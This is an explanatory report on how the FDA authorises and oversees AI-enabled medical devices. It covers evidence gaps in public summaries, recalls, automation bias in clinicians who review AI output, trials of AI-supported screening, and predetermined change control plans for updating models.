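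An AI device can reasonably trace its clearance back to a non-AI device if, for example, the old program measured nodules well and the new one gives the same measurements faster. But the figures suggest that the first device in a chain of clearances matters a great deal. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that a small number of De Novo classifications underpin a large share of later clearances. In eye screening, the first device had gone through a proper trial, whereas a chain that began with image-viewing software lacks such a trial.

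### What the public summaries contain

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most authorised devices. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (JAMA Network Open), checked the summaries for all 903 devices on the list up to August 2024. Lin and colleagues published another audit in JAMA Health Forum. The percentages below are shares of all the devices in each audit.

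| Public summary includes | Windecker and colleagues (903 devices) | Lin and colleagues (691 devices) |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical study, or a study design | 505 (56%) | 368 (53%) |
| Prospective data | 53 (6%) | 53 (8%) |
| A randomised trial | 12 (1%) | 6 (1%) |
| Data by sex | 145 (16%) | 49 (7%) |
| Data by age | 117 (13%) | 37 (5%) |
| Data by race or ethnicity | not counted | 17 (2%) |

The two teams read many of the same documents but sorted them differently, so small differences between the columns mean little. For the first row, Windecker and colleagues counted clinical performance studies, while Lin and colleagues counted summaries that stated a study design. Both found that about half the summaries gave no usable account of a clinical study. In Windecker and colleagues' count, 218 of these summaries stated that the company had done no such study, and 180 didn't state whether it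 had. Of the summaries that reported a study, half left out its design, and only slightly more than a third gave the device's sensitivity.

The rows on sex, age and race matter because a model can perform well on average but badly for one group, especially if the training data included few people from that group. Almarie and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies of heart AI, nine of which found significant differences in performance between racial or ethnic groups.

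Reporting has improved from a very low level. Lin and colleagues found that 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 had an assessment of performance across groups, compared with 19% of those cleared from 2021 on. A 2024 review in npj Digital Medicine found that only 3.6% of 692 summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people tested, compared with 15.5% for the 2024 devices in Almarie and colleagues' sample. The race and ethnicity figures only cover whether summaries describe who was tested. A summary can state that 12% of the patients were Black without giving the device's accuracy for them.

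More disclosure alone would not solve the problem, because the tests are small. A study of the median size, 300 patients, would include 15 Black patients with the disease if half of its patients were ill and one in ten were Black. If the software found 13 of those 15, its sensitivity for the group would be 87%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 98%. Even if the company published this result in full, a hospital would not know whether the device works for its Black patients.

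Accuracy also does not guarantee better outcomes for patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every device on the FDA's list up to early December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of these trials had a main endpoint such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In radiology, they linked three of 1,059 devices to a registered trial.

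The title claims more than the method can support. The researchers collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, so they missed any trial those pages didn't mention, including any run after clearance. The other audits each found 53 devices with prospective data in smaller samples, which suggests that 34 undercounts the devices with prospective tests. Lee and Youn also mention randomised trials in which AI helped doctors find more precancerous growths during colonoscopy. The true number of devices with outcome evidence is probably higher than three, but it would have to be a hundred times higher to cover a quarter of the list.

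### How much does the FDA see that the public doesn't?

These audits measure what the FDA publishes, not what companies have tested, which Windecker and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. Carey reports that the FDA releases summaries of safety and effectiveness but leaves out most of the information in the applications. FDA reviewers may well have seen results by age and sex that were left out of the public summaries.

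Some devices don't need a clinical study. Windecker and colleagues give the example of software that compiles a radiologist's work list. An update to a well-tested product may not need one either. According to the summary for the 2021 version of IDx-DR, the company provided no clinical data. An audit based on that document alone would therefore class one of the best-tested AI devices on the market as having no clinical study.

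The 56% figure therefore does not mean that 44% of devices are untested. But 218 summaries rule out a clinical study, so those devices do not have one that went unreported. Lin and colleagues also argue that the summaries should contain most data on effectiveness and safety, because their purpose is to present the evidence behind the decision. Unreported studies don't help a hospital choosing between two products. It has the summary and whatever the salesperson provides, and Lin and colleagues found a peer-reviewed publication for only 39% of devices.

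### Are untested devices recalled more often?

Recalls are one sign of whether thin evidence lets bad devices through. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of those recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate earlier research had reported for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

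They did not account for whether the device included hardware, which is a serious gap. A CT scanner has many more parts that can fail than a program does, and its maker may have less reason to report a clinical study if the AI is a minor feature. Including hardware could therefore make a device both less likely to have a reported study and more likely to be recalled, without one causing the other.

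The recalls that Lin and colleagues list show that this problem occurs in practice. Devices were recalled for a short battery life, a probe handle that might crack, a scanner loud enough to damage hearing, and lubricating grease that showed up as dots on head scans. No validation study of an AI model would have caught any of these. Other recalls were for software faults, such as flipped images or a wrong dose calculation, but these don't necessarily involve the AI either.

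Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, retested the link between clinical studies and recalls on Windecker and colleagues' 903 devices, this time including hardware as a factor. Before adjustment, the pattern was similar to the one Lee and colleagues described. Companies recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without. But they also recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

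When all the factors were included in one statistical model, the hazard of recall (its rate over time) was 4.45 times as high for devices with hardware. It was 1.39 times as high for devices whose summaries didn't say whether there had been a study, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, or no difference. For a typical radiology device with hardware, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and both estimates are very uncertain. Ren and colleagues still describe missing information as a risk factor because they had decided to accept an 80% probability of a higher risk as evidence, which is a low threshold.

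Validation may still make a difference. Ren and colleagues' method pulls weak effects towards zero, which guards against false findings but can also shrink real ones. They also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported after sale. If a device gives odd results because the company skipped validation, and users' complaints then lead to a recall, adjusting for those complaints removes part of validation's effect on recalls.

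The number of patients in clinical trials is the most informative input to *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool for predicting recalls, but its developers built it on Lee and colleagues' data, so it isn't independent confirmation. A better test would include only standalone software and only recalls that involve the model's output. Ren and colleagues' sample has just 14 recalled standalone programs, which is too few to support firm conclusions. Missing studies are correlated with recalls, and hardware probably explains a good part of that correlation, but it is unclear what explains the rest.

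Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective tests, or issue clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. The case for either is better made from the gaps in the summaries than from recalls. A company has to notice a fault before it can recall a device, and a model that misses slightly too many tumours may never give it a reason to look. (Windecker and colleagues add that the rules do not stop a voluntarily recalled device from serving as a predicate.)

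### The January 2025 draft guidance

In January 2025 the FDA proposed asking developers for more information, in a draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that covers applications for authorisation and the management of risk throughout a product's life. Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers* reported that the agency wants developers to approach it "early and often".

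A company that followed the draft would explain where its training and test data came from and how it kept the two apart. It would show that the people in the test data resemble the device's intended patients, and report performance for relevant subgroups with confidence intervals. It would also describe how staff will use the output and, for some devices, how it plans to monitor accuracy after release. The draft recommends putting key facts about the model into the public summary and offers a sample "model card", a short standard description of what a model does, how the developer tested it and where it may fail. Following these recommendations would address many of the complaints in the audits, but the draft would not make prospective trials compulsory because guidance doesn't bind companies.

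The FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft. In a plan for device guidance, the agency put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list", for documents it will publish if resources allow. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI is among the guidance topics for the 2027 fiscal year. Until the FDA finalises the guidance, a company can use the draft to guess what reviewers will ask for, but can still publish a summary that gives no results by sex, age or race.

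## Does a clinician's review make medical AI safe?

Regulators tend to set looser requirements for medical AI if a clinician will check its output. Decision-support software can avoid FDA review only if a professional can review the basis of its advice. IDx-DR, which works without a specialist, had to pass a kind of prospective trial that few radiology products have faced. Toro-Tobon (2026) notes in *Clinician in the loop* that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

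Toro-Tobon doubts that clinicians can reliably review AI output, and gives the example of a doctor who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan where an AI tool flags probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means extra paperwork, a worried patient and possible legal liability if the tool was right. Experiments mostly support this doubt. Clinicians often do better with AI than without it, but they are not good at catching its mistakes.

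### Why an accurate model may not make a doctor more accurate

Suppose 100 patients each have a cancer visible on their scans. A radiologist working alone finds 80, and an AI model working alone finds 90. If they make their mistakes independently, the radiologist alone would find 72 of the 90 cancers that the model flags and 8 of the 10 that it misses. How many they find together depends on how the radiologist responds when the model flags a scan and when it doesn't.

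| What the radiologist does | Found among 90 flagged | Found among 10 unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Accepts every flag, searches the other scans as usual | 90 | 8 | 98 |
| Accepts every flag, stops searching the other scans | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Dismisses 12 correct flags, searches the other scans half as well | 78 | 4 | 82 |

The last radiologist has a model with 90% sensitivity and finds only two more cancers than without it. (The table leaves out false alarms. A radiologist who accepted every flag would accept those too, so some dismissing is necessary.)

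Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice over one's own judgement. One form is searching less carefully because the software has raised no alarm, and the other is following a wrong suggestion. Both save effort, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that people defer more when a suggestion is harder to check.

### When the AI is wrong

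In a German-led experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

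This shows that expertise is only partial protection. Radiologists could be misled more or less often at work, because the error rate here was far higher than that of software in clinical use and no patient's care was at stake. Rarer errors would not necessarily be easier to catch, though, since a radiologist who sees one a month has little reason to stay alert.

A second experiment that Sánchez describes tested how readers perform when the software fails to flag a cancer. Ten British breast-screening readers each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% when using the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

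Despite both results, AI advice may still do more good than harm overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography, AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was correct and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong. With those effects, the feedback improves overall accuracy if it is right more than about a quarter of the time. People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

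### When doctors dismiss correct advice

Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. Staff who see many false alarms start to ignore alarms, including true ones. At the University of Michigan, only 12% of the patients flagged by Epic's first sepsis model had sepsis.

A trial in Kenya recorded how clinicians responded to individual warnings from an AI tool (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The tool reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a red alert if it classifies an entry as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of these responses unjustified. Alert fatigue, lack of time or disagreement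 with the advice could each explain these figures.

Doctors can also reject correct AI advice when they review it carefully. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and further readers arbitrate if those two disagree. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with a Google model for 45,602 past cases and had 22 readers arbitrate. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that, according to the women's later records, appeared between screenings. After arbitration, 9% were still flagged, not much more than the 6% that an all-human process found.

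The arbitrators had good reasons for many of these decisions. They cancelled about 3,900 needless recalls and dismissed about 117 cancers (estimated from the study's sensitivity and specificity figures), which is one cancer for every 33 false alarms. The AI had flagged 93 of those cancers, but in 36 of the 84 whose position was known, it had marked the wrong place, so a radiologist who saw nothing there was reading the image correctly. The decisions also affected no patients, and arbitrators in clinical practice might be more cautious.

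### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. If AI causes deskilling, clinicians become worse at checking AI the longer they use it.

The main evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared AI-free colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with AI-free colonoscopies from the three months after. They measured the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. This adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

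A fall within three months would be striking because all 19 doctors were experienced, but the study was not randomised, and something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients examined without AI in the second period may also have differed from those in the first. The study cannot show whether the doctors lost skill or just paid less attention, or whether any loss of skill lasts.

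The same kind of software helps while it is in use. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, it raised the detection rate from 40% to 55%. A hospital that always has working software might reasonably accept some loss of skill among its doctors in exchange, as long as it doesn't rely on them to notice what the software misses.

### The MASAI trial of breast screening

The best evidence that clinicians and AI can work well together comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system scored each mammogram's risk, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In earlier results, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the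 control group, and radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading.

The remaining question was whether the AI led radiologists to overlook dangerous tumours. If it did, there should have been more interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that the AI must not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the top of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just under that limit. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

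News reports, including ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presented the ratio as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The confidence interval includes the possibility of no reduction, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure and may be better.

According to ecancer's report, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so extra detections were presumably cancers that would have surfaced later, for instance at the next screening, or would never have caused harm. Detecting a cancer that would never have caused harm is overdiagnosis, which leads to treatment without benefit. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

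MASAI tested one AI system on one make of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. It also compared AI support with double reading, but in the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the study cannot show how much the human contributed to the result. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

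### Doctors with language models

Results are more mixed for diagnosis from a patient's history. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 US physicians on up to six written cases each, with half of the physicians given access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

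*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* analysed chat logs from two trials and found that doctors who pasted in the whole case scored no higher than those who typed short queries, which suggests that poor prompts do not explain the doctors' scores. How doctors combine the model's opinion with their own may matter more. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 82% to 85% this way, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the clinicians who worked with it.

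In another trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan could consult advice from ChatGPT on six cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate, serious errors. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment, even though all 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. The trial had no comparison group without AI advice and none without the course, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none or whether the course helped.

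Those three trials used written cases, but the Kenyan trial followed 9,691 real patients. They were treated by 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and are not doctors. Officers with the AI tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, and the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

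These trials tested GPT-4 and similar models, which are now old. A newer model would give wrong advice less often, but that alone would not make doctors better at recognising it.

### Should AI sometimes act alone?

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that human review will soon make some care worse. They reason that once a model is reliably better than doctors, a doctor who overrules it will more often replace a right answer with a wrong one. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that pairing people with AI improved results where people were better than the AI, but that the pair did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

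Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that one author runs the health company Curai Health and another has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated consultations.

Critics of autonomous AI argue that it removes the last person who could stop a mistake from reaching the patient. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. An autonomous model would also repeat the same mistake at every hospital that used it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran the Google mammography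 model at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, the images differed enough from earlier ones that the researchers had to reset its alarm threshold. But a doctor reviewing one patient at a time would probably not have spotted that problem.

The meta-analysis suggests that the answer should depend on the task. If missed cases and false alarms are equally bad, a reviewer improves yes-or-no decisions when the AI is wrong in most of the cases where the reviewer overrules it. In cancer screening, a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, so dismissing one cancer for every 33 false alarms cancelled could be a good or bad result, depending on how much worse.

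The evidence for autonomous AI is strongest for narrow, repetitive decisions with measurable outcomes, such as diabetic eye screening and clearing normal mammograms. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial that compared ordinary double reading with a system in which the AI alone cleared low-risk mammograms and radiologists read the rest with its help. The trial applied both strategies to the same 31,301 women. The AI system reduced reading by 64% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under double reading. It also recalled 15% more women, which exceeded the trial's limit. The extra recalls must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read, because the AI could not recall women on its own. AI may also be suited to adjusting insulin doses. Medical Economics describes a randomised trial in which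 patients using a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

Human review is better supported when the doctor can check quickly and see the data the AI used. If software draws a box around a possible growth during a colonoscopy, the doctor only has to look at that spot. But Sánchez points out that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

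Neither side has strong evidence about open-ended diagnosis. Models beat doctors on written cases, but in those cases someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to write down. Google's AMIE system outperformed physicians at drawing out symptoms in 159 simulated consultations. This result weakens that objection but doesn't show what would happen to real patients.

### What the FDA asks of designers

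The FDA's main tool for this problem is human factors testing, which checks whether the intended users can operate a device safely in realistic conditions. In its 2016 guidance, the agency tells makers to identify the tasks where a user's mistake could cause serious harm, redesign the product to prevent those mistakes, and then test it, generally with at least 15 people from each group of users. For software that marks suspected disease on scans, the agency's classification rules also require makers to show that readers perform better with the software. The label must describe the intended users, their training, how they should read the scans and when the software may fail.

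A reader study of this kind measures the doctor and the software together, so it directly addresses the problem in the table of 100 cancers. But its result is an average, which can hide what happens in the few cases where the software is wrong. The usual human factors test is even less likely to show what happens in those cases. If 15 people each review ten cases and the AI is wrong in one case out of 50, the test will include about three wrong outputs.

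There is little evidence for other design measures. The FDA encourages makers of decision-support software to explain the software's recommendations, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which explanations did not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increased trust in wrong advice. Another common suggestion is to ask doctors to commit to an opinion before they see the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who did so scored 82% and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, not a significant difference. The trial included no planted errors, so it was a weak test of the idea. None of these experiments tested whether a warning on a label changes what doctors do.

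Makers could use the method of the mammography and ChatGPT experiments, planting wrong outputs in their tests and counting how many the users catch. The FDA does not specifically ask for this in its 2016 guidance, which it wrote when it had authorised only a few dozen AI devices.

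## How can the FDA authorise a device that will change?

A predetermined change control plan lets the maker of an AI device update it without a new application for each change. The maker describes how it will test each planned change, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

### When a change needs a new application

The FDA's 2024 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, sets out the ordinary rules. The maker of a device cleared through 510(k) must file again before a major change to the intended use, or before any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, which generally needs new approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The maker initially decides whether a change reaches the threshold. If it doesn't, the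 maker just documents it, and makers with premarket approval also mention it in a periodic report.

Suppose the company with the bleed detector learns that its software misses small bleeds on a new type of scanner. It could retrain the model in a few weeks. But the retrained model might also behave differently on other scanners, so the company would probably need a new 510(k), which typically takes about five months. Meanwhile, hospitals would have to keep using the faulty version or switch it off. The company also has a reason to save its fixes for one large application or leave a minor fault alone. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that such bottlenecks could delay improvements that would help patients.

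But not every update improves a device. Feng, Emerson and Simon point out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) that manufacturers have sometimes changed medical products for commercial reasons, such as extending a patent or selling a supposedly better version. Frequent changes also make it hard for a competitor to show that its own product is better, because the product it is compared with keeps changing.

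### Locked models, adaptive models and local versions

A locked model gives the same output for the same input until its maker changes it. The maker can still retrain it and release a new version every month. An adaptive model keeps learning in use, so the same scan might get a different result on Friday than it did on Monday, even though nobody at the company decided to change anything. The FDA covers both kinds in its guidance, and asks makers to state whether people or software will implement each change and how often they expect changes.

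Makers also have to state whether they will give every hospital the same new version (a global update) or adapt the software to a particular hospital or patient (a local one). Local adaptation can be useful for software such as Epic's sepsis model, which needed very different alert thresholds at different health systems. But a company with 200 local versions has to test each one, with fewer patients to test it on. The FDA therefore asks makers to describe which local conditions would justify a change.

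Whether a model is adaptive is separate from whether it is local. A company could retrain a separate locked version for each hospital by hand, or it could pool data from all its customers and update a single shared model automatically every night.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA first proposed change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. A maker would submit two documents. One would describe the changes it expected to make, and the other, the "algorithm change protocol", would describe how it would keep the device safe. Feng and colleagues noted that the discussion paper contained no specific designs for such a protocol, which left open what test an update would have to pass.

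Congress gave the idea a firm legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker that follows an authorised plan doesn't need a new 510(k) or a supplement to its premarket approval for the changes it covers. The FDA may require labelling, performance standards for the changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. Section 515C covers only 510(k) and premarket approval, so for De Novo devices the FDA relies on its power to write special controls.

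The section also has a rule about predicates. If a company wants to use a device with a plan as its predicate, it must compare its own product with the version that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. Without this rule, a chain of predicates could run through versions that no reviewer had seen. (If the maker later gets a new 510(k) for the changed device, that version can serve as a predicate too.)

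The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version on 4 December 2024, then reissued it on 18 August 2025. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the earlier version's three-part plan and applies to the same three routes to market.

### What a plan contains

A plan begins with a description of the planned modifications. The FDA recommends that it include a limited number of specific changes, each with a reason and a performance target. A promise to "improve the model" would be too vague, because nobody could test whether the company had kept it.

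The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change. It has four parts:

- **Data.** The company describes how it will collect new scans and establish the right answer for each one. It has to keep the test data separate from the data it uses for training and tuning, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals.
- **Retraining.** The company identifies which parts of the software may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a fixed date.
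- **Performance evaluation.** The company sets the measures, the statistical tests and the pass mark in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version.
- **Release.** The company explains how it will install the update, inform users, watch for problems and, where applicable, go back to the previous version.

The plan ends with an impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. It also covers how the changes affect one another. For example, a company might plan to retrain its model and to accept images from a cheaper camera. Each change might be harmless by itself, but the retrained model might depend on details that the cheaper camera doesn't capture.

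If a new version fails its test, the company must not release it and must record the failure. However, according to *Small Change*, a law firm's blog post on the guidance (Baumhardt, 2025), the company may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This makes sense if, say, a corrupted file spoiled the test. But a company that looks hard enough for an excuse to repeat a test gets a second chance to pass by luck.

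A company that makes a significant change outside its plan, or doesn't follow the protocol, likely needs a new application. If the company goes ahead without one, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

### Which changes qualify

Every change in a plan must aim to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, and must not change its intended use. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from other machines, and adding a simple input such as the patient's age. A plan may also allow a maker to improve the device for a particular group within its existing patient population. The FDA's hypothetical examples show which changes it would and wouldn't allow in a plan.

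| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm software for intensive care | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin of the original | A claim to predict a crisis before it starts |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
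| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition, at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| X-ray software that flags misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lung as well |

In the ventilator example, the plan listed the change, but the company couldn't test it as promised. It therefore needed a new application, even though the new version may have been excellent.

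The FDA also generally expects changes to stay within the indications for use. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the agency relaxed this expectation slightly after industry comments. It now accepts that a plan might, for example, add another device or component that the software can work with.

### What users should be told

The FDA recommends that makers tell users in the labelling that a device contains machine learning and has an authorised plan, since an update may change how the device performs or how they should use it. After an update, the maker should describe what changed, which data it used and how well the new version performs. It should not list changes it hasn't yet made. The public summary of the authorisation should describe the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, though a maker may leave out trade secrets.

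The FDA suggests that makers consider whether users can decline an update, and whether the company will rerun old scans through the new version and contact patients whose results change. Both questions matter to hospitals, but the FDA doesn't recommend a particular policy on either.

### A plan for the bleed detector

Suppose the company with the bleed detector is writing its plan, and the detector's original version has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%.

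1. **Changes.** The company may retrain the model on new scans of adults and add new makes of scanner. It may not extend the software to children, to other conditions or to ruling out a bleed.
2. **Trigger.** It retrains when it has 5,000 new scans that experts have read, or when monitoring suggests that accuracy has fallen.
3. **Test set.** It tests each version on 600 scans with bleeds and 1,400 without, from eight hospitals that supplied no training data. A separate team holds the scans and tells the developers only whether a version passed.
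4. **Acceptance threshold.** The 95% confidence interval must rule out a loss of more than 2 percentage points in sensitivity or specificity, compared with both the original and the latest version.
5. **Fallback.** If a version fails, hospitals keep the one they have. If a version passes but causes trouble in use, the company restores its predecessor. Scans from an unsupported scanner stay in their normal place in the radiologist's queue.

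The original finds 540 of the 600 bleeds. Suppose the new version finds 546, because it catches 21 that the original missed and misses 15 that the original caught. Its sensitivity is 1 percentage point higher, with a confidence interval from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 3, so it passes on sensitivity. If it instead caught 15 that the original missed and missed 21 that the original caught, it would find 534. The measured loss would be 1 point, but the interval would extend to a loss of 3, so the new version would fail.

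A smaller test set makes it harder for a new version to pass. With 150 bleeds instead of 600, the interval would extend about 4 points in each direction, so a new version exactly as good as the original would fail. A company with a small test set has to either collect more scans or ask the FDA to accept a wider margin.

### Fibresolve, an update made under a plan

Fibresolve is software that examines chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under that plan. The study team included the software's maker, Imvaria. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity,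 the amount of air they can breathe out. If that information is missing, the software uses version 1.

The company tested version 2 on the same 300 patients as version 1. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 people with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217, compared with 29. The researchers acknowledge that these differences could be due to chance, but the plan required only that version 2 meet the original minimum standards (a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%) and be no more than 10 points worse than version 1. It passed easily, since the confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1.

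A margin of 10 points is wide for a test with a sensitivity of 41%. A version that found only 31% of patients would miss about a quarter of those whom version 1 finds, yet it could still count as "non-inferior" if the company had enough data to be sure that the loss was no larger. This update probably did no harm, but the case shows that the protection a plan offers depends heavily on the margin, which the maker proposes and the FDA accepts.

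### How small losses add up

Accuracy can decline over a series of updates, just as it can along a chain of predicates. If a plan lets each version be up to 2 points less sensitive than the last, ten updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 70%. If each version can instead be at most 2 points less sensitive than the original, sensitivity cannot fall below 88%, however many updates the company makes.

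Statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be "not much worse" than the last one. Feng and colleagues studied bio-creep in medical AI. They call a new version *acceptable* if it is no more than a set margin worse than the old one on every measure, such as sensitivity, and better on at least one. In symbols, version *f′* can replace version *f* if m<sub>k</sub>(*f′*) ≥ m<sub>k</sub>(*f*) − ε<sub>k</sub> for every measure *k*, and m<sub>k</sub>(*f′*) > m<sub>k</sub>(*f*) for at least one, where m<sub>k</sub> is the score on measure *k* and ε<sub>k</sub> is the margin.

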